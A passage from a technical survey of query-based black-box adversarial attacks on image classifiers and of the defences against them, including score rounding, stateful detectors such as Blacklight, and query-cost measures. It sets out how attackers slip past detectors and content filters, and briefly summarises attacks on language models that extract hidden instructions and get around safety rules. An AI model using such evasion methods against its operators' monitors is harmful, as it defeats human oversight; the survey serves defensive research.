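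Nie and colleagues measured similarity more directly for two models with public weights, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar, even if their internal numbers are arranged differently. The CLIP models resembled both targets in several of their later layers. But the measure describes similarity on ordinary images, and Nie and colleagues note that a high score does not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

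An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights cannot make this comparison and has to judge the surrogate by the target's outputs, as P-RGF and P-BO do.

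## How far a query limit can be enforced

The experiments described so far fixed in advance how many queries an attacker could use to correct a surrogate, but on a real service that number depends on what the operator can enforce. A thousand queries cost only a few dollars, and rate limits do little to slow them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, so 1,000 queries could be sent in 33 seconds.

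Account controls matter more. An operator can require a credit card or phone number for each account and close accounts that look suspicious. These controls make queries more expensive but don't cap the total, because an attacker can open new accounts.

The risk of detection depends on what the target is for. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that Facebook users can upload 1,000 pictures at once, but a picture that a filter recognises as banned content may get the account suspended. Some targets allow no queries at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a victim's scanner that the attacker cannot query.

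### How little a label reveals

A hard-label answer is one of K possible labels, so it carries at most log₂ K bits. That is 3.3 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and just under 10 bits for the thousand classes of ImageNet. 1,000 queries therefore give an attacker at most about 3,300 bits on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, on ImageNet.

Real attacks get much less information per answer than the maximum, which requires all labels to be equally likely. If 99% of queries return the original label and the rest return one other label, an answer carries 0.08 bits on average, and 1,000 answers carry about 81 bits. On the boundary between two labels, where both are equally likely, an answer carries one bit.

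Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use Fano's inequality to turn such figures into a minimum number of queries. To pick out one of M equally likely possibilities with an error probability of at most δ, an attacker who gets I bits per answer needs at least

((1 − δ) log₂ M − 1) / I

queries. Suppose that only one corner of the perturbation ball fools the target. A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, so with δ = 1% and the full 3.3 bits per answer, finding the right one takes at least 915 queries. For an ImageNet image with 268,203 inputs, it takes at least 26,600.

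The hard-label attack ADBA averaged 377 queries on images of that size. For so few queries to be enough, either a great many perturbations must fool the target, or the attacker can guess most of a successful one beforehand. An attack is therefore still possible with a small number of bits, even though they are too few to learn the target in detail, as the metric entropy of smooth functions already suggested.

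Kaneko and Baldwin also measured attacks on seven language models. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, get around safety rules or recover deleted text. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. With the model's scores for each possible next word, they needed about 100, and with its full written reasoning, they needed a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the answers, the number of queries needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information per answer.

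The paper's main formula, log₂(1/δ)/I, cannot be a strict minimum for the number of queries. If an answer reveals a yes-or-no property exactly, I is one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives ten queries for an error probability δ of 0.1%.

### Withholding or altering scores

The simplest defence is to return only the label. This gives a Gaussian process almost nothing to fit, and P-BO can no longer measure how far its surrogate network's loss is from the target's. In the targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues in 2018, hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. The protection has since shrunk. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, ADBA needed less than twice as many queries with labels alone as Square Attack needed with scores. Returning only the label also deprives ordinary users of the confidence score, which helps them decide when a person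 should check the result.

Rounding probabilities to two decimals is a compromise that takes little from users but usually hides the differences an attacker needs to measure slopes with tiny steps. Each rounded probability has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, and most changes much smaller than 0.01 disappear.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial detector of adult images that returns only a whole number from 1 to 5. A standard hard-label attack reduced the median change to 32/255 after 172 queries that the detector classified as adult content. On an ImageNet classifier, the same attack reached 8/255 after 244 queries of the corresponding kind. They think the attack did worse on the detector mainly because its input is rounded, since the service accepts only ordinary image files, in which pixel values are whole numbers.

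The operator can force an attacker to average many answers by adding random noise to the scores, or to the image before classifying it. To detect a change of 0.001 through independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, an attacker needs on the order of 100 answers. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that noise in the image can change the label and so lowers accuracy for everyone.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) instead changes the scores after classification in a way that never changes the label. The defence divides the possible margins, meaning the lead of the top class over the next, into intervals of length τ. In its simplest version, it reverses the direction within each interval by reporting

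2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

in place of the true margin L, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 1, a true margin of 2.3 becomes 2.7 and a true margin of 2.1 becomes 2.9. An attacker who has just made progress therefore sees a worse score and discards the change. A surrogate fitted to such scores would learn local slopes with the wrong sign.

The reported margin is never wrong by more than τ, and the operator can adjust the confidence so that it stays accurate for users. But the defence is weaker against attackers who know about it. *Dashed Line Defense* tested a later version of this defence on ImageNet and reported 61.7% accuracy under ordinary attacks and 41.5% under attacks adapted to it.

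*Dashed Line Defense* proposes a mapping with jumps, so that neither a rise nor a fall in the reported margin reliably indicates progress. A larger τ may protect better but distorts the scores more. Defences of this kind do nothing against attacks that use only the label.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Most attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for this pattern. Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. It then averages the distances from a new query to the 50 most similar queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account.

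On CIFAR-10, one hard-label attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times. Another needed 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries and clears its memory after each detection. An attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image. But this detector cannot catch an attack that finishes within 50 queries, and P-BO averaged fewer than 20 on CIFAR-10.

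Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would set off the detector if someone sent them all as queries. If each of an honest user's queries had an independent 0.1% chance of setting it off, the user would have a 63% chance of losing the account within 1,000 queries. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate. Storage is cheap, at no more than $0.14 a month even for a user who always queries at the maximum rate.

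*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison fast enough to check each query against earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image. It converts each window into a number with a secret one-way function (a hash) and keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, the operator refuses to answer but doesn't ban the account, so an honest user flagged by mistake loses only that answer.

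Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, detection usually took two to seven queries, though one slow attack took 28 and 48 respectively. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The earlier detector caught fewer than 2% of the individual queries on CIFAR-10, so attackers who kept switching accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1%, and a million fingerprints take about 2 GB of storage.

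Attacks that use fewer queries are harder to detect. Li and colleagues thinned recordings of five attacks to ten queries each. The detector Blacklight caught at least 91% of the recordings for three of the attacks, but only 48% and 31% for the other two. Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who gets exact gradients and needs about three queries, and Blacklight missed 19% of those attacks. A good surrogate network brings a real attacker closer to this situation.

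Detectors can also interfere with training a substitute network. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that Papernot and colleagues' method makes each new training image by slightly changing an earlier one, so those queries are similar too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that ordinary queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that adaptive attackers have weakened these detectors.

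### Attacks that send no queries

None of these defences affects an attack built entirely on a surrogate network trained elsewhere, because the attacker sends nothing to the target until the image is finished. Chen and colleagues state this limit. The transfer attacks on commercial multimodal models worked this way. In the theoretical setting of Głuch and Urbanke, an attacker who knows the training data and a deterministic training algorithm also needs no queries, because they can rebuild the target exactly.

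The operator therefore has to change the network. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples made with several other networks. In one transfer attack, the share of altered images that fooled the classifier fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but its error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, November 2025) found that making a network more resistant to transfer attacks can make it less resistant to query attacks. Zimmer and Karame varied ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They then tested the resulting networks against a transfer attack, which used ten surrogates and no queries, and Square Attack, which used 500 queries. Both attacks were limited to changes of up to 8/255. The table shows the networks' accuracy, so higher is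 better for the defender.

| Target | Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, one network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks averaged | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks averaged | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| ImageNet, one network | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
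| ImageNet, one network | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |

Across all settings, lowering the learning rate improved accuracy under the transfer attack by up to 64 percentage points, and raising it improved accuracy under Square Attack by up to 28 points. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the transfer attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network used on its own to 0%. A query limit would therefore have protected that network only from Square Attack, the weaker of the two.

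Zimmer and Karame explain the trade-off by smoothness. A high learning rate produces a smoother network, so an attacker has to change an input more to change its label. A low rate produces a network whose gradients resemble a surrogate's less. The median cosine similarity with one surrogate's gradients fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. This measurement supports the explanation better than their formal bound on transfer does, because in that bound a less smooth target, taken by itself, makes transfer easier.

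The benefit may also be smaller against an attacker who tunes the surrogate's training, because all ten surrogates used the default settings. On ImageNet, the lower rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by nine points but reduced ordinary accuracy by 22 points.

The trade-off can be avoided. A search over all the settings found one CIFAR-10 network with 87% ordinary accuracy, 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under Square Attack. Adversarial training gave 69% and 68% under the same two attacks, with 86% ordinary accuracy, but it can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per network.

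### What a query count leaves out

Attack papers usually report the average number of queries, which treats all queries as equally costly. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that for a content filter this is wrong. They call a query "flagged" if the filter assigns it to the class the attacker wants to escape, and propose the measure

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

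In six tests of hard-label attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with the original class standing in for banned content, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged. The most economical attack sent 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If each query costs $0.0015, as on Google's service in 2019, and each flag costs the attacker $1 in accounts (an invented figure), the queries cost $0.49 and the flags cost $244.

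Ranking attacks by total queries can be misleading when flagged queries matter more than ordinary ones. Debenedetti and colleagues modified one attack to send 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times more ordinary ones. The modified attack is far worse by total queries, but it could be better if a flagged query counts as much as about 1,000 ordinary ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects to ignoring ordinary queries and minimises a weighted total of both kinds, for any given ratio between their weights. Even a few hundred flagged queries would be plenty to alert a defender, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), and could lead to blocking or human review.

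The distinction matters less for untargeted score-based attacks. The label stays the same until the attack succeeds, so every query except the last is flagged and the usual count is nearly right. Average query counts are still a poor guide when a detector is running. If the detector reacts after seven queries, the operator needs to know what share of attacks succeed within seven, not the average number of queries under a budget of 1,000.

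The usual count can also leave out queries sent while preparing the surrogate. Głuch and Urbanke include them in their definition of query complexity. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use the target's answers to retrain surrogate networks or set the weight of each one. They also found that a newer attack's claimed advantage over an older one no longer held once the older attack used surrogate networks too.

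As with the generative surrogate, how much the preparation matters depends on the number of images attacked. P-BO's surrogate saved 68 queries per image on one CIFAR-10 classifier and required no target queries to train. If an attacker had needed 10,000 queries to train an equally good surrogate, it would have saved queries overall only after about 147 images.
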